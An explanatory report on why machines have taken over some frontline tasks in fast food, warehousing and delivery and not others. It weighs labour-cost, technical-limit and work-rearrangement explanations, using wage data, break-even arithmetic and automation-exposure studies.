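# Automation of frontline work in fast food, warehousing and delivery: which tasks, and why

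## The work, its tasks and what counts as automating them

Frontline work in fast food, warehousing and delivery is the hands-on labour that gets a meal or a parcel to the person who ordered it. Restaurant crews take orders and cook them, warehouse workers store goods and retrieve them, and couriers carry meals and parcels to the door. Automating this work means having machines or software do parts of it. For more than a decade, forecasters have expected most of the work to disappear, but machines have taken over some parts and very little of others. Economists, engineers and firms disagree about why. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the work consists of, how many people do it, and what would count as a machine replacing them.

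### What the workers do

In a fast-food restaurant, a worker takes the order, at a counter or over a drive-through speaker, and takes the payment. Someone cooks the food, someone assembles it the way the customer ordered it, and someone bags it, checks the bag against the ticket and hands it over. Workers clean between orders throughout the shift. At the lunch peak each member of the crew may stay at one station for an hour, while late in the evening two people may do everything. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs and wages, accordingly puts most of the crew in one broad occupation, fast-food and counter workers, who take orders and serve, and may also take payment and prepare food. It counts fast-food cooks separately.

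A fulfilment centre is a warehouse that stores goods and sends them out as individual customer orders. Workers unload incoming trucks and stow the contents, finding each item a place on a shelf or in a bin. When an order arrives, pickers take its items out of storage, packers box them, and other workers sort the boxes by destination and load them onto outgoing trucks. Between these steps, workers or machines move the goods across the building. Moving and sorting mostly involve boxes, crates and pallets of regular shape with a label on the outside, whereas picking and stowing involve single items as varied as paperbacks, glass jars and bags of dog food.

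Delivery has the fewest steps. A courier collects the goods, travels, finds the address and hands them over. The "last mile" is the trade's term for the final leg from a local depot, shop or restaurant to the customer. A parcel driver leaves a depot with a full van and works through a long list of stops, whereas a meal courier usually waits at a restaurant for one or two bags and rides straight to the customer. Finding the address includes parking, working out which entrance belongs to which flat, getting through a locked gate and climbing the stairs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Couriers and Messengers* defines the industry by parcels that one person can handle without special equipment, and describes any sorting and transport that firms need within it as "generally mechanized". The pick-up and the doorstep are therefore the parts of the trip that depend most on people.

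### How many people, and at what pay

Fast food employs far more people than warehousing or delivery. Statisticians include it in limited-service restaurants, where customers order and pay before they eat. In September 2026, these restaurants employed 2,425,700 women, or 52.3 per cent of their staff, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That implies a total of about 4.6 million employees. Coffee shops and snack bars are a separate category, with roughly another million employees by the same calculation.

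Fast-food cooks and counter staff earn low and nearly identical wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food Services and Drinking Places* gives a 2024 median hourly wage of $14.49 for fast-food cooks and $14.48 for the occupation that includes fast-food counter staff. The average for everyone in food service was $21.09 in April 2025, but that figure includes full-service restaurants, caterers and bars, along with their managers, so it is a poor guide to what a fast-food chain saves when it cuts an hour of crew time.

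Warehouse work pays about 50% more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* lists 1,836,400 employees in the industry in November 2026, a preliminary figure, and average pay of $26.97 an hour in October. That average, too, includes managers. In 2025, the median was $21.49 for stock clerks and order fillers, the group that contains most pickers, and $22.06 for people who move freight and stock by hand. Those two occupations accounted for about 890,000 of the industry's jobs. Not all of these jobs were in fulfilment centres, because the industry also includes cold stores and general warehouses, some of which ship goods by the pallet without opening any boxes.

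Courier and messenger firms employed about 1.1 million people in August 2026 and paid an average of $25.48 an hour in July, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median hourly wage in 2025 was $22.93 for drivers of light delivery trucks and $19.27 for workers the agency classifies as couriers and messengers. The drivers' mean wage was $27.82, almost five dollars above their median, so a well-paid minority pulls the average up. These figures exclude the postal service.

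The employment totals also leave out many of the people who deliver restaurant meals. Couriers who work through apps such as DoorDash or Uber Eats are mostly self-employed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that the payroll survey behind the totals excludes self-employed people. The survey counts jobs, not people, so someone who works mornings in a warehouse and evenings in a burger restaurant is counted twice.

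Tax records include some of the couriers missing from payroll figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Businesses are Key Contributors to Gig Activities and Economic Growth Nationally* (2025) lists couriers and messengers among the industries that contribute to the gig economy, in which people sell services on demand. Most of these workers appear in the Bureau's statistics as one-person businesses with no employees. The number of such businesses in transportation and warehousing rose from 1.5 million in 2015 to 4 million in 2023, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Nonemployer Statistics*. This total does not show how many people are app couriers, because it covers the whole sector, including taxi and ride-hailing drivers. It also counts a person who delivers two evenings a week the same as a full-time courier. Still, it shows that payroll figures could leave out many couriers,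 which matters for judging automation. The official employment figures would not change if a delivery robot took trips from self-employed couriers, but they would show job losses if a firm replaced employed drivers with contractors, even though no machine was involved.

Hours differ as much as wages. The average working week was about 40 hours in warehousing in late 2026, about 32 in courier firms in July 2026, and 25 in food service in the spring of 2025. Where so much of the work is part-time, a manager can cut a good deal of labour by shortening shifts, without reducing the number of people employed. Wages are also only part of what a worker costs a firm. Courier firms recorded 8.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, and warehouses 4.5 in 2025, against 2.4 in food service in 2023. The higher rates give courier firms and warehouses a reason, largely separate from hourly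 pay, to mechanise heavy lifting.

### Why the task is the unit

A job consists of several tasks, and machines for this kind of work nearly always do only one or a few of them. As an invented but plausible example, if a restaurant serves 300 orders a day and each takes a cashier one minute to enter, order-taking uses five hours of labour. If the crew works 60 paid hours a day, a machine that took every order perfectly would free one-twelfth of that time, even if a quarter of the staff were employed as cashiers.

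Those five hours are also spread unevenly over the day. If 60 of the orders arrive between noon and one o'clock, they fill one person's hour, and automating them could let the manager roster one fewer person at lunch. In mid-afternoon, orders may take only ten minutes of an hour, and the person who takes them is still needed for the other fifty to bag, restock and wipe tables. The freed minutes lower the wage bill only if somebody can regroup the remaining tasks into fewer or shorter shifts.

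New tasks also offset some of the labor that automation saves. Someone has to restart the ordering screen when it freezes, refill the machine that dispenses the fries and show confused customers where to tap. Forecasts that whole occupations will vanish tend to leave out both the regrouping and the new work.

### Four ways a task can leave a worker's hands

A worker may stop doing a task for any of four reasons, only one of which requires a machine that can do what the worker did.

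In the clearest case of automation, a machine does the task. In a parcel depot, for example, a scanner reads the label on a moving box and a belt diverts the box down the right chute. A person used to read the address and throw the parcel into a cage.

A firm can also hand the task to the customer. At a self-service kiosk, the diner looks through the menu, enters the order, checks it and pays. The kiosk sends the order to the kitchen, but the diner does most of the cashier's former work without pay.

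Work can also move to someone far away. A restaurant can put a screen on the counter and have a cashier in a lower-wage country greet customers and ring up their food over a video link. A person still takes every order, and the restaurant still pays for that person's time, though at a different rate and often through another company.

Finally, the firm can change the process so that the task is unnecessary. A retailer that ships a blender in its own carton, with an address label stuck on, does not need a person or a machine to pack it.

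Kiosks and video cashiers both leave nobody behind the till, but only kiosks save paid hours, because a video cashier is still a person, working remotely. Kiosks avoid the hard technical problem in order-taking, which is understanding speech over engine noise, by having customers press buttons to order. Voice AI, software that holds a spoken conversation with the customer and enters the order, has to solve that problem.

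Real systems often mix the four. A delivery robot may drive itself along most of a route while an operator steers it remotely across a difficult junction, and the customer then walks down to the kerb to fetch a meal that a courier would have carried upstairs. A useful measure for such systems is the intervention rate, the share of machine-handled orders, picks or trips in which a person has to step in. Two robots may look identical in a company's video, but one that needs help on one trip in three requires far more staff than one that needs help on one trip in a hundred.

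### From what a machine could do to what it changes

Writers use "automation" to mean at least four things, and the restaurant with 300 orders a day can illustrate the differences. For example, it could install an ordering system and keep all its staff.

Exposure is an estimate of how far existing or foreseeable technology could do a task, whether or not anyone uses it. Order-taking is therefore as exposed in a restaurant that has automated it as in one that has no plans to. A task can have a high exposure score even if no workplace has automated it.

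Adoption means use in normal operation, so the restaurant has adopted the system once customers routinely order through it. A two-week trial does not count, nor does an announced plan to install the system in a thousand branches. Adoption can also be partial. If a third of the customers still order at the counter, the system handles 200 of the 300 orders and a cashier handles the other 100.

Displacement is a fall in paid human hours because a machine does the task. Here it is zero, because the crew still works 60 hours and now spends the five hours that went on taking orders on bagging, cleaning or getting food out faster. If the manager had cut the rota to 55 hours, displacement would have been five hours, even if the cut came from shorter shifts or an unfilled vacancy and no one was dismissed. In practice, it can be hard to establish that a machine caused a fall in hours. The National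 Restaurant Association's *Total restaurant industry jobs* reports that US restaurants and bars employed only 55,000 more people in November 2026 than in February 2020, but that total alone cannot be used to separate the effect of machines from that of weak trade or a shortage of applicants.

Avoided hiring is growth in output without the extra workers it would once have needed. Before the installation, 300 orders a day took 55 hours of work other than order-taking. If that work grows in step with orders, the same 60-hour crew can now serve about 327 orders a day, 9 per cent more. Without the machine, that many orders would have taken about 65 hours. If orders rise by that much, the owner does not advertise the extra shifts. Nobody loses a job and headcount stays flat, but the machine has still reduced the demand for labour. Avoided hiring is the hardest of the four to observe because it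 rests on a comparison with hiring that did not happen. For the same reason, an owner's statement that "we kept all our staff" can be true without showing how the machine affected employment.

### Three explanations of the pattern

There are three competing explanations for why machines do some of these tasks and people still do the rest. The first is labour costs, with firms buying a machine only when it costs less than the labour it actually saves. The second is technical limits, with machines used where objects, places and requests are predictable enough for them to work reliably, and people doing the other tasks almost regardless of the wage. The third is that firms mainly rearrange the work, shifting tasks to customers, contractors, remote staff or other crew members, and that much of what is called automation removes few jobs.

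Median pay for fast-food cooks and counter staff differs by only one cent an hour. If machines spread faster at the till than at the grill, the hourly wage cannot be the reason. A labour-cost explanation would have to depend instead on the price of each machine and the number of hours it saves.

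## The case that labour costs decide

On the labour-cost view, an owner compares the cost of a machine with the cost of paying crew to do the same work, and chooses the cheaper. Machines for different tasks differ widely in price. A software firm can copy an ordering program to another restaurant for almost nothing, but a manufacturer has to build, ship and install every robot arm for a fryer. So even when wages are the same for both tasks, an owner may automate ordering and still pay people to cook. Economists who take this view count a machine's clumsiness as a cost, since somebody has to be paid to correct its mistakes.

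### The break-even rule

An owner who follows this reasoning automates a task when

H × W > P + U + S + E

H is the number of paid hours a year that the owner stops buying, or would have had to buy without the machine. W is the full cost of an hour of labour, including the wage, the employer's payroll taxes, injury insurance, any paid leave, and the cost of hiring and training. In the United States, the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes alone adds 7.65 per cent to the wage, or $1.53 to an hour paid at $20.

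The right-hand side is the annual cost of the machine. P is the purchase cost, which is either a yearly subscription or the price divided over the years of use, plus interest. U is upkeep, which covers repairs, cleaning, parts, power and software updates. S is supervision, the cost of the people who watch the machine and step in when it fails. If the restaurant's own crew steps in, the owner can subtract that time from H instead of including it in S, but should not do both. E is the cost of errors, such as remade meals, refunds and lost customers, beyond what a person's errors would have cost. It can be negative if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the crew did.

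Dividing the machine's annual cost by H, the hours of labour it saves each year, gives the break-even wage, the hourly labour cost above which the machine is cheaper. The number of hours saved therefore matters as much as the wage, and is much harder to find out.

### Fifty hours a week at McDonald's

In September 2026, McDonald's chief financial officer, Ian Borden, told investors that the company's voice AI for the drive-through could eventually cut at least 50 labour hours a week in a typical restaurant (Durbin, 2026, *More tech and hand-breaded chicken coming to McDonald's*). This is the company's own figure, and *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as unaudited. The US rollout does not start until 2027.

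Fifty hours a week is 2,600 hours a year. The table below shows what those hours are worth in wages alone at the federal minimum wage, at the 2024 median for fast-food counter staff, and at $20, California's minimum for fast-food workers at the start of 2026.

| Hourly wage | All 50 hours cut from the rota | Only 25 hours cut |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $18,850 a year | $9,425 a year |
| $14.48 | $37,648 a year | $18,824 a year |
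| $20.00 | $52,000 a year | $26,000 a year |

Suppose that the system costs $30,000 a year in subscription, upkeep, supervision and errors. This figure is invented, because McDonald's announced voice ordering as part of a much larger programme. If the manager can cut all 50 hours a week, the break-even labour cost is $11.54 an hour. The system then easily pays for itself at $20 or at the median wage, but loses money at $7.25. If the manager can cut only 25 hours, the break-even doubles to $23.08, and the system loses money even at California's $20.

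The second case is realistic because orders are spread across the day. Fifty hours a week is about seven hours a day, which averages about 24 minutes in each hour at a restaurant that opens for 18 hours. The manager cannot send a worker home for those 24 minutes, because the same worker also bags food and pours drinks. The manager can cut a whole post only at the lunch and dinner peaks. If these peaks last three and a half hours a day, the manager saves about 25 hours a week, and the remaining 25 become slack or time for other jobs.

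Owners also have a reason to buy machines in groups, because they can't cut part of a worker's paid hour. A voice system that frees 24 minutes of an hour saves no wages on its own, and neither does a drinks machine that frees the other 36. If one worker was doing both tasks, installing both machines removes the post.

Borden said that McDonald's did not intend to reduce staffing, and that employees could spend the time saved on hospitality or on breading chicken by hand. The rule only partly accounts for this. Adding hand-breaded chicken to the menu takes extra labour, and if voice ordering frees up that labour, the owner avoids hiring and those hours belong in H. Time spent on friendlier service counts only if it brings in enough extra sales to cover its cost.

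Supervision reduces the saving further. If each order takes a minute, 50 hours covers 3,000 orders a week. If a worker has to spend the full minute on one order in ten, the restaurant loses five of the 50 hours saved. Firms can reduce this loss over time. According to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), the burger chain's voice AI handles 1.1 million orders a month, and half as many need crew intervention as in January. Going from one order in ten to one in twenty would save two and a half hours a week in the McDonald's example, worth $2,600 a year at $20 an hour. The gain would be larger if interventions became so rare that nobody had to keep a headset on.

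Order volume affects the rule through H. A system that saves one minute per order saves 33 cents an order at $20 an hour, so it needs 90,000 orders a year, or about 250 a day, to cover $30,000. At $7.25 an hour, it needs about 680 a day. The savings can therefore be too small in a quiet restaurant that pays high wages or a busy one that pays low wages.

### A vendor's arithmetic

Machine sellers usually make the labour-cost case with the most favourable value of H. Miso Robotics, which makes the fry-station robot Flippy, puts the cost of staffing one fry station at more than $7,300 a month where the minimum wage is $20 (*21 states just raised their minimum wage*, press release, 2026). This is a sales claim, but the multiplication is correct, since $7,300 pays for 365 hours a month at $20 an hour, or 12 hours a day every day of the year.

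The release also gives a yearly cost of about $86,870, including payroll taxes, benefits and scheduling inefficiencies. That is inconsistent with the monthly figure of $7,300, which comes to $87,600 a year before any of those extras and more than $94,000 once payroll tax is added.

The assumption behind the 12 hours, that somebody does nothing but fry from late morning until late evening, is more important. In a restaurant where the fry cook spends half that time assembling burgers, a robot that did all the frying would free at most $3,650 worth of labour a month. Miso Robotics also claims that most operators recover their investment within 12 to 24 months. If that claim rests on saving all 12 hours, saving six would lengthen the payback period to between two and four years, and upkeep would lengthen it further. At the median wage for fast-food cooks, $14.49, the full 12 hours are worth only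 about $5,300 a month.

The company's chief executive, Rich Hull, adds in the release that automation "isn't about replacing workers". Borden said much the same about McDonald's. But if automation is to pay for itself through labour savings, paid hours must fall, or at least grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

### When the saving is small

Whether a machine that passes the break-even test is good or bad for workers is a separate question. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the most influential account of it. The paper models production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives either to labour or to capital, meaning machines and software. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it and can do it more cheaply than a worker. Both conditions must hold, so high wages alone do not lead a firm to automate a task that no existing machine can do.

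Automation then affects the demand for labour in opposite directions. The displacement effect takes tasks away from workers. The productivity effect works the other way: lower costs let the firm cut prices and sell more, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. New tasks in which people do better than machines also raise it, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. The balance is easiest to see in an identity:

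total wages = value added × labour's share of value added

Value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. In the model, automation always lowers labour's share, but it can raise value added. If a restaurant has value added of $1 million and pays 60 per cent of it in wages, and a machine lowers that share to 57 per cent, value added has to grow by more than 5 per cent before total wages recover.

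Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that fails to produce such growth "so-so", and on their account it threatens workers more than highly productive automation does. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine does the same work for $19, the owner buys the machine. The worker loses $20 an hour, but the owner saves only $1, far too little to lower the price of a burger or attract new customers. If the machine did the work for $4, the saving would be $16, and some of it could pay for more staff elsewhere in the restaurant or in the businesses where customers spend what they save.

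Automation that follows a wage rise is especially likely to be so-so. A restaurant owner will not buy a machine that costs the equivalent of $15 an hour when labour costs $14.48. If the wage rises to $20, the owner buys the machine and saves $5 an hour compared with keeping the worker. But the work still costs 52 cents an hour more than it did before the rise, so the restaurant has no reason to expand.

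Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence covers the whole US economy. They attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their model is useful for reasoning about restaurants, but their findings are not specific to them.

Autor and Kausik (2026) also dispute the gloomier reading of the model in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They argue that a falling labour share usually raises average wages, because the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour, and output per hour can grow faster than the share shrinks. They estimate that in the United States a 1 per cent fall in labour's share raises the average wage by about 2.4 per cent, and that the share's decline accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes a competitive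 economy. They also accept that wages may fall in some sectors even if the average rises, and those sectors could well include the ones where cashiers' shifts get shorter.

### Why existing restaurants change slowly

If labour costs decide which tasks are automated, one would expect a restaurant to cut its crew soon after the minimum wage rises. Aaronson, French and colleagues (2016), in *Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage*, found no detectable change in employment at the fast-food outlets that stayed open. They estimate, however, that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increases the share of outlets closing in a year from 5.7 to 7.1 per cent, and the share opening from 8.7 to 9.9 per cent.

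Their explanation is a "putty-clay" model. Before a restaurant opens, its owner can choose any mix of equipment and staff, like shaping soft putty. Once the kitchen is built, the mix hardens like clay, and the restaurant needs the same crew for the same output until it closes. The owner can resell the equipment only at a loss, so an ageing restaurant stays open as long as its revenue covers wages, ingredients and the equipment's resale value. When the minimum wage rises, the weakest restaurants can no longer cover these and close. Prices rise because every competitor pays the new wage, and new restaurants replace the closed ones with kitchens that need fewer people per meal.

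The rise in openings distinguishes this model. If existing restaurants could re-equip freely, they would face the higher wage on the same terms as new ones, and Aaronson and colleagues calculate that closures would then rise and openings would fall. In the putty-clay model, job losses start small and grow over years as mechanised outlets replace the old ones, so a study that stops after a year or two would miss most of them.

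Aaronson and colleagues had to infer that the new outlets were more mechanised, because their payroll records contain no information about equipment. Their main estimates, which show increases in both closures and openings, leave out outlets with 15 employees or fewer. When they included outlets with as few as one employee, the overall increases almost disappeared, although openings by chains still rose.

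Existing restaurants can probably replace labour with technology more easily now than in the early 2000s, when the wage rises in the data took place. A restaurant can connect voice AI to its existing speaker post without remodelling. Kitchen equipment still has to fit the kitchen, so an owner may wait for a refit to install it. McDonald's US franchisees typically spend up to $450,000 a decade on required remodels, according to Durbin, and Borden said the company would phase in its new investments as markets and individual franchisees became ready.

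### Scale, and who pays

Chains reach break-even before independents because they spread the cost of development over many restaurants. A voice system has to be trained on the menu and connected to the till and the kitchen screens, and the work has to be redone whenever the menu changes. If this costs $20 million a year, it adds about $435 a year per restaurant for a chain of 46,000, but $100,000 for a chain of 200. That is nearly twice the $52,000 that the McDonald's example could save at $20 an hour. With other costs at $30,000 a restaurant, a chain would need about 900 sites to break even.

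An independent restaurant can buy from a vendor, which spreads its costs over many customers, but the vendor has to repeat part of the work for every sale because each independent has its own menu and perhaps a different till. A chain with a standard menu does that work once. Chains also buy equipment in bulk and can try a machine in a few branches before committing the rest. An independent that picks the wrong machine has no other branches to absorb the loss.

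Franchising complicates the advantage, because the company that develops the machine is usually not the one that saves the wages. Independent owners run about 95 per cent of McDonald's restaurants, according to *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a productivity makeover* (Estrada, 2026). They employ the crews and keep any savings on wages. McDonald's collects rent, typically 6 to 23 per cent of a restaurant's gross sales, according to Sherwood News' *McDonald’s has a new strategy*. Because this rent depends on sales, McDonald's receives nothing extra when a franchisee cuts $52,000 from the wage bill, but between $3,120 and $11,960 more when sales rise by the same amount. The franchisor therefore gains directly from machines that increase sales, but only indirectly, through financially healthier franchisees, from machines that save labour.

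This may be why McDonald's is paying part of the bill. Its plan requires US franchisees to spend an extra $800,000 over time, and its target is for the average US restaurant to gain about $100,000 a year in cash flow. At that rate, a franchisee would take eight years to recover the money. With its support, McDonald's estimates four years, which implies that rent relief and capital contributions cover roughly half the cost. PYMNTS notes that the $100,000 combines savings from restaurant software, the supply chain and marketing. The investment also covers much more than voice ordering, so these figures do not show whether voice ordering pays for itself.

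### Where machines should appear first

If labour costs determine where companies automate, machines should spread first where wages are high. A chain with restaurants in California and in states that keep the federal minimum wage would automate the Californian ones earlier, unless it is cheaper to run one system everywhere. Machines should also reach busy restaurants before quiet ones and large chains before independents. After a wage rise, new and newly refitted outlets should have more machines than those with unchanged kitchens.

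The size of the workforce should matter too, because hours are easier to cut where many people do the same task. In a warehouse with 100 full-time pickers, a machine that saves a tenth of each picker's time frees 400 hours a week, and the manager can run the same volume with 90 people. In a two-person late-night restaurant crew, the same saving gives each worker six spare minutes an hour, but the manager still has to schedule both. Warehouses also pay more and have more injuries to insure against, so on this view they should automate well before restaurants. App delivery labour can be cut one trip at a time, because platforms generally pay couriers by the trip. A robot that takes over a delivery saves the whole payment for it, so it only has to cost less per trip than the courier.

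## The case that technical limits decide

The break-even rule depends on the hours a machine saves, and a machine that cannot do the task saves none. Many roboticists, and the economists who follow their work, think this is still the usual situation in frontline jobs. If no machine can reliably pull a glass jar from a crowded bin or carry soup up three flights of stairs, an employer cannot automate those tasks, whether labour costs $7.25 an hour or $20. On this view, wages matter only once a machine is reliable enough to use.

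### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A decade later, the robot company Physical Intelligence reported succeeding only 75 per cent of the time at folding harder items such as jeans, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

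One explanation, from Schaal (2025) in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, is that people had a very long time to evolve sight, grasp and balance, so almost everyone is good at them. Mathematics and programming came late, so people find them hard and differ widely in ability. A restaurant can hire a teenager with no experience because the teenager already has the sight, grasp and balance that are the difficult part of the job. The label "low-skilled" is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do the work.

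People also cannot explain much of what they do. A packer who can lift a bag of crisps without crushing it could not tell an engineer exactly how much force to use. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Newer robots learn from examples instead of written rules, which avoids the problem only if somebody records enough examples. The internet contains plenty of text but very few records of grip force.

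### What makes a task hard for a machine

Moving goods across a floor is much easier for a robot than picking them up. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A robot crossing a room also doesn't have to manage contact forces, and engineers can be more confident that its training in simulation will work in a real building.

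Variety is the first difficulty for a robot that handles objects. A robot that moves identical crates can repeat one motion, but one that picks customer orders may need a different grip for each item. Soft items change shape when the gripper touches them, so the camera's earlier measurement of their position becomes wrong. An item at the bottom of a bin may be hidden until the robot moves the one on top, which disturbs the rest. The robot must grip a tomato slice firmly enough to hold it but gently enough not to tear it, and a camera alone cannot measure that force.

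A robot's surroundings matter as much as the objects it handles. Someone may leave a tray in the wrong place, or two workers may reach across the counter where the robot arm is about to move. A warehouse can fence off an area for its robots, but a narrow kitchen at lunchtime doesn't have the room. Exceptions also cause problems, such as a torn label, a leaking bottle or a customer who has changed their mind. Each is rare, but at a busy site some of them happen every day.

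Employers can remove some of the difficulty of automating a task by changing the workplace. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives the example of Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva put barcode stickers on the warehouse floor, and the robots read their exact position from these, so they did not need to recognise their surroundings. Delivery companies cannot adapt every staircase in a city in this way.

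### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Most frontline tasks have several steps, and a failure at any one can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. For example, if each of ten steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 90 per cent of the time.

In an invented example, a robot assembles burgers in ten steps. Each burger it makes correctly saves a worker 30 seconds, but each failure takes five minutes of a worker's time, because somebody has to notice it, clean up and make the burger again. The restaurant sells 300 burgers a day, so a perfect robot would save two and a half hours of work a day.

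| Success at each step | All ten steps succeed | Failed burgers a day | Staff time spent on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 120 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 29 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | 3 | 15 minutes |

Raising the robot's success rate at each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the time it saves from about seven minutes a day to two and a quarter hours. The wage is the same in both cases, and even if it doubled, saving seven minutes a day would be worth very little.

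Average speed matters less than failure rate, because the owner can often add a second slow machine, but adding a machine with the same failure rate does not reduce the share of burgers spoiled. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and argue that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. That argument suits warehouses better than restaurants. Twenty hours at a quarter of human speed equals five hours of a person's work, which is useful if orders can wait overnight, but a restaurant cannot assemble burgers at three in the morning to sell at noon.

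A robot completes more tasks if it can recover from its failures. Frey and Osborne listed failure recovery as a separate problem, since a robot that has dropped something must first detect that it has. If the burger robot detected nine in ten of its failed steps and could retry each of those once, it would complete all ten steps, each 99 per cent reliable, about 98.9 per cent of the time. A failure the robot cannot recover from is worse when help is farther away. A warehouse attendant can walk over to a jammed arm, but a delivery robot stuck in the middle of a road needs a remote operator or somebody who will travel to it.

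### The forecast of 2013

Frey and Osborne's paper is the best-known attempt to turn technical limits into numbers. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled each of 70 occupations 1 if equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations with nine variables from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. Three of the variables concern perception and handling: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. The other six concern creativity and social skill. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model relating the variables to the 70 labels and used it to calculate a probability of automation for every occupation.

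They estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70 per cent, over "perhaps a decade or two". In fast food, the occupation that included most crew scored 92 per cent, and cooks scored 81 per cent. In warehouses, people who move freight and stock by hand scored 85 per cent, and stock clerks and order fillers scored 64 per cent. In delivery, couriers and messengers scored 94 per cent, and drivers of light trucks scored 69 per cent.

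Employment then grew in all three industries. Warehousing and storage went from roughly 700,000 jobs in 2013 to 1.84 million in November 2026, according to payroll figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jobs at courier firms rose from about 550,000 to 1.1 million, and jobs at limited-service restaurants grew by a smaller proportion. This growth does not strictly refute the paper, because Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might do and did not forecast headcount. Online shopping also created so much extra work that machines could have taken over many tasks without a fall in jobs. But Frey and Osborne took the highest probabilities as a sign of early replacement, and 13 years later people still do most of this work.

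Part of the trouble is that O\*NET rates dexterity by how demanding people find a task. Screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. Moravec's paradox implies that such a scale will mislead anyone who applies it to robots, because packing oranges at speed is easy for people to learn and hard for a machine. Frey and Osborne's probabilities have held up less well than their judgement that robots were unlikely to fully overcome their problems with perception and handling within a decade or two.

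Some of the model's estimates also conflicted with the researchers' labels. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94 per cent chance of automation. When Frey and Osborne tested the model on occupations they had held back, it ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled not automatable about 90 per cent of the time. But that test measured only agreement with their labels, since there were no outcomes yet to compare.

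Other forecasts of the period have a similar record. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic note that a prominent study rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### Language models, robots and opposite rankings

Schaal designed an index to go out of date less quickly by scoring what makes a task automatable in principle. Three language models rated some 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much trained workers differ in performance, how much digital data exists, how little tacit knowledge the task needs, and how small an advantage the human brain has. Schaal averaged the factors equally and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight.

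Management, science and technology jobs were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs the least. Logistics analysts, who plan the movement of goods at a desk, had the second-highest score of any occupation. Fast-food crew, warehouse workers and couriers appear in neither the top five nor the bottom five. Their jobs need little training, which raises their scores, but involve a lot of physical handling, which lowers them. Schaal's ranking is broadly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's, but it is not independent evidence for Moravec's paradox, because the language models were instructed to give physical tasks a low score on one of the four factors.

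Indexes built for language models rank frontline work low for a simpler reason: they measure how far a job relies on abilities that software has, such as reading and writing. A robot index starts from different abilities. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, listed 16 robot capabilities, including grasping, moving over ground and planning a route, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities. They then calculated

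exposure of an occupation = Σ(R × I × L) ÷ Σ(I × L)

where the sums run over the 52 abilities. R is how strongly an ability relates to the robot capabilities, I is how important the ability is in the job, and L is the level the job requires. R can range from 0 to 16. It is 11.75 for spatial orientation and 0.31 for written expression, so a job that consists of finding one's way around scores far higher than one that consists of writing.

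With this method, courier and express delivery services rank 15th of 250 industries and warehousing 20th. Transport and material-moving occupations are about one standard deviation above average for exposure to robots and 0.73 standard deviations below average for exposure to language models. Food preparation and serving is only 0.22 standard deviations above average for robots and 0.77 below for language models. Across 22 groups of occupations, the ranking for robots is almost the reverse of the ranking for language models.

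A high rank does not mean that a robot can do the job. Hand sewing is among the five most exposed occupations, even though robots handle soft materials such as cloth badly. Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound that ignores cost and current performance.

### Possible, but at what price?

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the exposed work would be worth automating. They compared the cost of building and running computer-vision systems for visual tasks, such as checking ingredients, with the wages employers paid for the same work. At the costs of the time, automation was worthwhile for only 23 per cent of those wages. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking food quality. A perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would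 cost.

Variety also raises the cost of automating a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the complexity of more than 420 vision tasks by the number of separate judgements each requires and the number of categories the system must tell apart. Checking whether a machine works needs two categories, while identifying animals might need 500. A restaurant camera that checks bags would need more categories for a long menu than for a short one.

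The gap between what is possible and what is worthwhile is even wider for robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that present-day robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of all job tasks. If prices kept falling at their past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

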